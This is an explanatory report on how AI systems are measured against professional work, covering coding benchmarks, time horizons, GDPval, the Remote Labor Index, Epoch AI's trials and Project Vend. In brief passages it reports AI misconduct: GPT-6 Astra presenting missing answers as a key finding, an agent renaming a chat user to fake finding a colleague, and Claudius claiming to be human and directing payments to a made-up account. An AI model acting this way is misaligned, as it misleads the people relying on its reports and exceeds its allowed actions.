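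Senior SWE-Bench is based on the view that most coding tests treat an AI system like a junior engineer, because someone else has already worked out what to build and written it down in detail. Snorkel AI reports that the benchmark's instructions are typically about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. One is written like a message from a worried colleague. It describes a database backlog that keeps growing for hours until somebody restarts the system, and the agent has to find out why. Feature requests require changes to 11 files on average.

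Senior SWE-Bench has two scores. The basic score counts solutions that work. The other, which Snorkel AI calls the "tasteful" solve rate, counts only those that also follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary code and compare well with an expert's solution. In the November 2026 results, the best models produced working solutions about 60% of the time and tasteful ones less than 40%.

| Test | What earns a pass | Best score | Reported by |
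|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, random quarter | All hidden tests pass | 13.86% (Devin, March 2024) | Cognition |
| SWE-bench Verified | All hidden tests pass, on screened problems | 80.9% (early 2026) | OpenAI |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | All hidden tests pass, on longer tasks | 80.3% (2026) | OpenAI |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | The solution works | 62.1% (Claude Opus 5) | Snorkel AI |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | The solution works and meets the quality standards | 39.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Snorkel AI |

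The tasteful score relies on the judgments of two AI models. Snorkel AI calibrated them against human reviewers, but the score may partly reflect the models' preferences. The basic score avoids that problem and separates models that older tests could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the 23 models on Senior SWE-Bench, with working solutions on 9.5% of attempts, although its preview version led the Vals AI ranking on the "PhD-level" science questions.

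Results also vary sharply between tasks that look alike. Leading agents solved one performance problem in the document manager Paperless-ngx in 89% of attempts and another in the same project in 11%. A manager deciding what to hand over would have trouble predicting which one the agents would usually solve, as the Answer.AI team did with Devin.

### Would the project accept the code?

Hidden tests stand in for the judgment of the people who run a project. METR (2026) compared the two directly. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 AI-written changes as they would any pull request. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of the changes had passed the automated tests.

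Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore treated 68% as a full mark, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' verdicts were on average 24 points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

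Some rejected changes passed the tests but did not fix the reported bug, and some broke other parts of the program. In others the code worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These quality problems matter to an employer because other engineers have to read and change the code for years. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures came from poor code quality rather than failed tests. GPT-5 wrote clearly lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

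Each model had a single attempt, which put the AI at a disadvantage because human contributors usually receive comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the rejections, and it does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. However, the maintainers overlooked the lack of new tests, which a project would normally require, and this favored the AI. METR found signs that the gap between the two scores was widening with newer models, but the effect disappeared when it counted only the models that were best at their release.

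The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the rejection rate may now be lower. But the gap between passing the tests and being accepted probably persists, as the two scores on Senior SWE-Bench suggest. METR adds that this gap makes it a little less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its early-2025 experiment.

### Wrong data that passes every test

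Errors in data are harder to notice than the clumsy code a maintainer rejects, and Hua and colleagues show how tests can miss such errors. They audited APEX-SWE, a benchmark described as a collection of economically valuable engineering work. In its Integration tasks, an AI system must connect business software, for example by moving records from one program to another.

One of these tasks supplies a file, users.csv, and asks for a script that uploads it to an online storage service, in a folder named after the date. The benchmark simulates the service, and six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty, correctly formatted file appears in the right place. None of the tests compares the uploaded rows with the original file.

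Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty versions of the script. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled all the email addresses. Each version passed all six tests. In a company, the first would add fake customers to the database. Adding a single comparison between the upload and the original file made all three faulty scripts fail, while the correct one still passed.

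They then read the test code for all 25 public Integration tasks. In 12, the tests checked all the content that should have come from the source. In 10 they checked part of it, and in 3 none. The gaps were mostly in tasks that handle many records at once, which is a problem for anyone considering automating record-keeping. The fully checked tasks usually produced one record or one value. In a task about archiving customer support tickets, a script passed all 14 tests by uploading an empty table and reporting zero tickets, without ever opening the ticket system.

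The classification was careful. Two people classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25, and a third person's classifications later matched the list they settled on exactly. But the audit shows only that wrong work could pass. Hua and colleagues wrote the faulty scripts themselves and did not measure how often AI systems make such errors. The benchmark's scores can't show this either, because the tests give the same mark to a correct upload and a scrambled one.

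### What a time horizon measures

Pass rates are awkward for comparing AI with people, because 80% on easy tasks may show less ability than 40% on hard ones. METR's *time horizon* instead measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The name misleads many readers into thinking it measures how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

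METR pays engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

This kind of curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model completes half of the eight-hour tasks, 80% of the two-hour tasks and 20% of the 32-hour tasks.

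GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The newest figures come from METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest time horizon at about one human work week, reached by models including GPT-6 Astra, and says that it is doubling every 3.6 months. The two values come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the increase in little more than a year is still very large.

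METR acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain. In the spring, its tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours, which is one reason it added longer tasks. METR (2026) had examined how much the results depend on its choices when the set contained about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35%. The range of plausible values often ran from half the estimate to double it. If the new estimates are equally uncertain, "one work week" could mean anything from 20 to 80 hours.

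### Why half of eight-hour tasks is not an eight-hour day

A time horizon of eight hours, the length of a working day, does not mean that an AI system can replace an engineer, or even half of one. METR rejects the idea that such a system could automate all jobs, and two of its reasons apply even to a single engineer. First, the people who set the human times had never seen the code before. An engineer who has worked on a system for three years might finish in two hours what takes a newcomer eight, so the AI matches a new hire on the first day. Second, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

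The word "half" can also mislead, because it describes an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could hand over the first group entirely if it knew which tasks were in it, but otherwise someone has to check everything.

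How much work the company saves depends on how long checking takes. Say an engineer gives an agent an eight-hour task, spends one hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. With a 50% success rate, she spends five hours on average and saves three. If the instructions and checking take four hours, she saves nothing. Both calculations assume that she notices every failure, but the evidence from maintainers and from APEX-SWE suggests that she would miss some if she relied on tests alone.

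The same calculation is much more favorable to the AI by late 2026. With a 40-hour time horizon and k still equal to 1, an agent would succeed at about 83% of eight-hour tasks, and the engineer would spend a little over two hours on each. When a program can check the result, she can also let the agent try several times overnight and pay only for the computing. A firm that did mostly such tasks would need far fewer engineering hours for the same output.

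Much of an engineer's work has no automatic check, however, and the newest results suggest that AI is weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. One likely cause is that developers can train a model by automatically rewarding it for correct code or a correct proof, but it is much harder to reward it for choosing a good research question, when the answer may take months to appear.

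## Samples of paid work judged against professionals

Professionals can often judge work in their field that no program can check, and several tests released since September 2025 rely on this. Their designers collect work that employers or clients pay for, give AI systems the same instructions, and ask judges whether the results are as good as a professional's. The output may be a sales quotation, a legal analysis or an animated advertisement, so these tests are closer to real jobs than exam questions or bug fixes are.

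Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of these tests. OpenAI's GDPval samples tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train AI systems, made APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients.

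| Test | Source of tasks | Average human time | Information supplied | Judge | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote from their own work | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | Professionals who don't know which work is human | 47.6% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026), 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers devised | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | An AI model with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
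| RLI | 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | Trained evaluators who compare the work with the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025), 4% (February 2026), 15.8% (July 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |

GDPval and RLI both report a *win-or-tie rate*, the share of tasks on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. RLI calls this the *automation rate*, which is easy to misread. A rate of 41.3% means that the AI's work was judged at least as good as the professional's on 99 of 240 projects, not that AI can do 41% of jobs or 41% of any one person's job. APEX-Agents has no human work for comparison and scores the AI's answers by whether they match a list of facts.

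### How OpenAI compared AI with professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected 44 occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of the American economy. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total earnings that people do mostly on a computer. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the tasks in a government database of occupations as digital or non-digital, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

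Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional made in response. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation in a spreadsheet, using a price list and the relevant World Health Organization standards. Reviewers checked each task five times on average.

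The comparison with AI uses 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation, and OpenAI has published them. A professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the first round, every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving each model nine verdicts per task.

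The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders comparing the same pair of work samples gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls any win rate toward the middle, which slightly overstates how well a weak system did and understates how well a strong one did.

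Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round, in September 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. It did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did best on accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. An employer might reasonably prefer accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents more thoroughly, among other changes, its win rate rose by five percentage points, and the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared.

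By February 2026 the best score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), from GPT-5.2 Pro. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for the new model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may have a small unfair advantage because some tasks are now set in the past, and a model with web access can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks are of this kind, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. This could account for a few points of a 37-point rise, but not most of it.

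Patwardhan and colleagues expected GDPval to have no upper limit because OpenAI could replace the human work with the output of ever stronger models. The test would still measure progress, but it would no longer compare AI with people. The score cannot exceed 100% against human work, and with graders who disagree this often, even a much better system would lose some comparisons by chance. A score of 85% may already be close to the practical maximum.

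AI companies have since moved on to other tests. OpenAI cites scores on mathematics, puzzle and cybersecurity tests, but none on GDPval, in the opening summary of its GPT-6 Astra launch. Anthropic's main comparison table for its November model, Claude Fable 5.2, uses RLI instead of GDPval.

### What OpenAI left out of GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only self-contained tasks that a person can do at a computer. It leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. Each AI system also gets one complete set of instructions and one chance to answer, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers gave the models less context in a separate experiment, performance fell.

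In the test, the account manager preparing a price quotation receives the request and the price list together, and both are correct. At work, she might have to ask the customer which model they meant, notice that the price list is last year's, and get approval for a discount. The AI could produce a better spreadsheet than hers and still be unable to do the rest.

OpenAI included occupations in which up to 40% of tasks were not digital, so even a perfect score would leave those tasks untested. It also based its estimates of savings on the model assisting experts, not replacing them. In the main scenario, an expert asks the model for a draft, checks it, tries again if necessary, and does the work herself if no draft is good enough. The savings therefore depend on an expert who can recognize a bad draft.

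### Projects that freelancers had already sold

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses whole projects that clients paid for. The team paid an average of $41 per sample for old work from 358 experienced Upwork freelancers, and kept 240 of 550 projects after checking that they were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Scale Labs' official ranking page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives a mean completion time of 28.9 hours but a median of only 11.5, because a few projects took very long. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

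Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which work is the freelancer's.

Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because pass rates at launch were so low. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. An agreement figure for the newest models, which pass far more often, would be more informative.

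In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Almost half of the failures involved poor quality, including pictures and 3D models that looked childish. More than a third involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too early. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. By February 2026 the best score had reached ten projects, or 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The difference of four projects could easily be luck.

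The large increases came later. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists it at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%.

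With 240 projects, the standard error of the 41.3% score is about three percentage points, so the lead over GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be chance. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on this test below its maximum reasoning effort, so a higher score may be possible. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out the model's RLI result as evidence that it can handle tasks previously impossible for AI.

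### Why July's best score has two values

Some accounts, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's July score as 16.1%. The Decoder reports in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% figure matches 35 passes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the others. According to the Chinese technology site 新智元 (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out probably did little to distort the result.

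The newer figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators seem to have assessed the remaining 22 projects after access returned and accepted three of them. Either figure is fine for following the trend, but 15.8% is the better one for comparisons with later models.

### How much of the rise came from better tools

RLI's testing conditions improved at the same time as the models. In the first evaluations, the AI systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. In later ones they had more time and more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%.

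By July each system had up to 24 hours, a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor where a project needed one. A second AI agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which charged more per token. The Center for AI Safety says this reviewer improved results but doesn't say by how much, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise from 4% to 16% came from the models.

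The July scores are still valid despite the better conditions, because an employer who uses AI can also install software, allow more time and add an automatic reviewer. The earlier scores therefore probably understated what the models could have done at the time. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, and the change of model is the most likely reason.

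### Why one test gave 74% and another 4%

In February 2026 a manager could have read that AI matched or beat professionals on 74% of tasks in GDPval, or that it could complete 4% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Different models achieved those two scores, but most of the gap came from differences between the tests. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its extra-high reasoning setting and 2.5% on RLI at medium.

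Much of the difference between the RLI and GDPval results came from the kind of work. RLI includes only projects that an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, so it has many 3D models, product images, videos and sound recordings. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce text or Microsoft Office files. Brand and Burnham point out that AI models in general were weaker at tasks involving images, audio and video than at text.

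The systems also lacked some of the tools freelancers use. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, the operating system of RLI's virtual computers, so the AI had to use less capable substitutes. In another version of the test, the AI had to generate video with a separate Google model, Veo 3, which often garbled on-screen text and would have made a freelancer's videos worse too.

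Project length is a more doubtful explanation. Brand and Burnham cite it as one reason for the low scores, since RLI's projects took people four times as long as GDPval's tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by the hours people had spent on them, the AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center decided not to calculate a METR time horizon for RLI because that measure depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer.

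The Center's examples make the finding plausible. Transcribing music or testing a fast-moving computer game may not take a skilled person long, but the models could not do either well. They could, however, produce digital art or code in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The evidence is limited, because Fable 5 passed only 38 projects. Dividing the projects into four equal groups by length would leave an average of nine or ten successes in each, too few to reveal a modest trend with length. The hours are also the freelancers' own estimates, although they match the prices fairly well.

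If the finding holds, employers cannot assume that AI can do small jobs but not big ones. They would have to find out which kinds of work it can do, as the engineers who tried Devin had to.

Both tests supply everything the AI needs and nothing else, which probably raises their scores compared with office work but doesn't explain the gap between them. APEX-Agents was the only one of the three designed to recreate a messy workplace. One task is to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folder includes files about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. The best score in February was 30%, although the tasks took experts only two hours on average.

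Clutter is only one possible reason for that score. Mercor used AI models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham cannot tell whether this made the tasks less typical of real work. They also suspect that the test system held the models back by giving them 79 special tools to manage, many of them versions of ordinary programming tools that the models would have used better directly.

### When an AI grades the work

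Judging RLI projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opens the professional's work and the AI system's work in real applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI system's version. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until its acceptance rate for four older systems was close to the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%.

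The judge then graded two newer models much too generously. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, about 2.9 times the 6.25% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, although the comparison apparently covered only about six systems.

An AI judge missed the flaws in one of GPT-5.5's projects. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look at its shape. The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge failed because judging the work required operating professional software, which is also what AI workers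 are worst at.

The judge's strictness had been about right for older models, whose work was often visibly bad. Newer models' failures look finished, so a judge that relies on appearance will accept more of them. An employer's checking system that worked on last year's AI may therefore pass bad work from this year's, just when the better-looking output makes people less inclined to check.

Other tests that use AI judges may have similar problems. OpenAI trained an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them. These rates also do not show whether the grader's errors all lean in one direction, as they did on RLI. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares the work of different AI systems.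 It includes no human work, so it can rank models but cannot show that any of them equals a professional. In November Mowshowitz noted that Opus 5.5 still led Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 passed nearly twice as many projects on RLI.

This problem affects APEX-Agents less because about 90% of its answers are text and its AI judge checks them against a list of specific facts. Brand and Burnham consider this method reasonable. A checklist can still miss whatever its writers left out, as happened when faulty scripts passed the APEX-SWE tests.

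### What high scores would mean for jobs

Brand and Burnham conclude that AI should become more useful as its scores on these tests rise, but that even very high scores would not show that it can do all the work of a digital profession. The tasks are too well defined and too separate from the rest of a business. They expect AI to assist workers more than replace them. As in programming, people would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, handing it to AI and checking the result.

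They wrote this when the best RLI score was 4%, and expected RLI to take the longest of the three tests to saturate. Nine months later the best score was ten times as high, so the 4% was not a sign that freelance media work was safe for years. But the argument about jobs does not depend on a low score. RLI's designers left out projects that require direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, so even a score of 90% would not show whether AI can do that work. The fast rise is a good reason to expect that AI will soon do more of the tested work, but a weaker reason to expect the same for untested work.

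A firm can also cut staff without full automation, and the calculation for an engineer with a coding agent applies to a designer too. Suppose a designer has ten projects that would each take her 12 hours, and an AI system succeeds on four of them, close to Fable 5.2's rate. If she takes an hour to check each of the ten results, she spends ten hours checking and 72 doing the other six projects herself, or 82 hours instead of 120. A studio with a steady amount of such work could manage with about a third fewer design hours, even though the system fails on most projects.

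That estimate depends on the designer's work resembling RLI's projects, with a complete brief that doesn't change halfway through. Staff designers also attend meetings, know what the company tried last year and look after files that other people need. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

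Brand and Burnham's conclusion is weakest for freelancers, whose clients often buy a finished product and nothing else. If the AI's version is as good, the client's choice depends mainly on price. The average project in RLI cost $600, and the spending limit for Fable 5 was $150. A client who tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only if the AI fails would pay, on average, up to $150 plus $600 times the chance of failure. This is cheaper than going straight to a freelancer if the AI succeeds more than 25% of the time.

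At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, that client would have paid up to $655 on average and lost money. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same limit, the average falls to about $502. Most attempts cost less than the limit, which would lower these averages, but the client also has to spot the failures, and half of the projects cost $200 or less. For a $200 project with a $150 attempt, the AI would have to succeed 75% of the time for the client to break even.

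The first evidence from this market shows a shift in demand, not a simple collapse. On November 10, 2026, a day after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of the platform that RLI's projects came from. It reports that demand is moving between kinds of freelance work, and that projects related to AI have larger budgets and more hours. The study is too early to show what happens when a model can complete two in five projects.

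## Trials that give AI an employer's own work

When an employer tries AI on its own tasks, someone needs the result and knows what is wrong with a poor one, whereas the judges in most of the tests described so far had no use for the work. Epoch AI, whose staff make charts, write short reports, build data tools and plan research, has published several trials of this kind. Its staff do nearly all their work at a computer, so that work should suit AI better than most jobs do.

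### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to choose tasks that people in a job do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the exercise as AI improves. Ho thought this was an underrated way to track AI's effect on real jobs, because benchmarks kept running into the same bottlenecks. The agents failed all of the tasks, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

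Epoch AI later expanded Ho's trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of its regular tasks. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published results for six models in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

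Epoch AI scored the models' output with the rubric it would use for an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%, and no model reliably met the standard. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did poorly even on the clearly defined tasks.

The leading models did best at coding and data analysis. They also suggested promising directions for research, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only its write-up.

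Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked it for a graphic. The model's chart was cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. Designers learn what to leave out partly from colleagues' reactions to earlier drafts, and that knowledge is hard to put into a brief.

Working for a long time without help does not seem to be the main obstacle. Mantell and Stewart also report on SpireClimb, a test in which AI systems play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking through a long series of decisions. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. Unlike making a chart for a newsletter, the game has fixed rules and a clear win or loss.

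### Why 65% of a rubric is a failed task

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% on the rubric does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have earned their points on the easier items. They say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

A model can meet most of a rubric's requirements and still rarely finish a task. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in about 1.3% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would complete the task 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the gap between the rubric score and the completion rate would be smaller in practice. But the pattern suggests that the share of usable work can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, so an employer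 who tracks only finished tasks may get little warning.

Epoch AI has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it removes each task that AI learns to do, the average score will cover only the work that AI still cannot do, and it will understate how much of the whole job AI could take over.

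The standard may also be stricter than the one new employees meet. Managers often send back a new hire's first draft, and in METR's study of code changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. To show that a model is worse than a new hire, Epoch AI would need to score new hires' first attempts with the same rubric.

### The November models and the general ranking

In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real Epoch tasks. Hong reports that none met the employee standard. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

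The index and the work trial rank models only roughly the same way. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they tied on Epoch AI's tasks. The trial had only 11 tasks, so the tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, and the three-point gap on the index may not matter in practice.

Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its eight-point gain over its predecessor was almost as large as the rise from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, which Mantell and Stewart call a big jump, but the model still did not meet the employee standard. The index can help an employer choose which model to try, but no score on it marks the level at which a manager could stop checking the work. However, "none met the standard" would be equally true of models that scored 66% and 96%,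 so the verdict alone gives little idea of how close they came.

### From a simulated company to a simulated workday

Researchers led by a team at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany in December 2024. It simulates a small software firm with its own websites for code, files, project plans and chat. An AI agent receives 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, human resources and finance. For some tasks, the agent has to get information from colleagues played by a language model.

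The designers divided each task into checkpoints worth points, and gave an agent half its score for the points it earned and the other half only if it finished the whole task:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if complete, otherwise 0)

The best system at launch, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks and had an average score of 34.4%. It earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed about 30%. In one failed task, the agent could not find the right person in the company chat, so it renamed another user to match that person's name.

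The same work can get very different scores under different scoring rules. Work that met 65% of an equally weighted rubric would score 65% by Epoch AI's method and 32.5% by TheAgentCompany's. Upwork used a stricter rule when it tested three models on 322 completed freelance jobs. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labeled them critical, important, optional or pitfall, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. A job counted as complete only if the AI met every critical and important criterion, so work that met 65% of the rubric would score zero if it missed even one of these.

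TheAgentCompany's results are now only of historical interest. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a newer test in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days, during which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow company rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

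These two scores correspond to 39 and 31 successes out of 56. If each day is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is about nine points, so luck could explain part of the 14-point lead, but not the gap between these two models and most of the others. An employer who tried one of the weaker models and concluded that AI was useless for office work would be mistaken.

Even so, Fable 5.2 failed almost a third of the days. A simulated office is also tidier than a real one, because its designers know each day's correct outcome and score against it.

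### Project Vend: a month of running a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through Anthropic's chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The trial had no rubric, but it was easy to see whether the shop made money.

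In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI called Claudius ran a shop that started with $1,000 and fell below $800 in value. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and let them talk it into discounts. For a short time it also insisted that it was a person and would deliver orders in a blazer and tie. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" for such a business, though it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

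Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. It switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better records of customers, stock and costs. The shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money on its sales. Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive, but this helped much less than making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

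The agent remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. When Andon Labs set up a similar shop in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation.

Much of the improvement between the two phases came from tools and procedures, which an employer can change, and from better models, which have improved several times since. The early losses are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform. They are more useful as evidence for the value of long trials, because Claudius could answer most single requests sensibly, and many of its worst mistakes appeared only when customers kept pushing or when small losses added up over weeks.

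Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, because many of them enjoyed testing the agent's limits, which most people buying a drink would not do. But a few such customers are a normal risk for a company that deals with the public.

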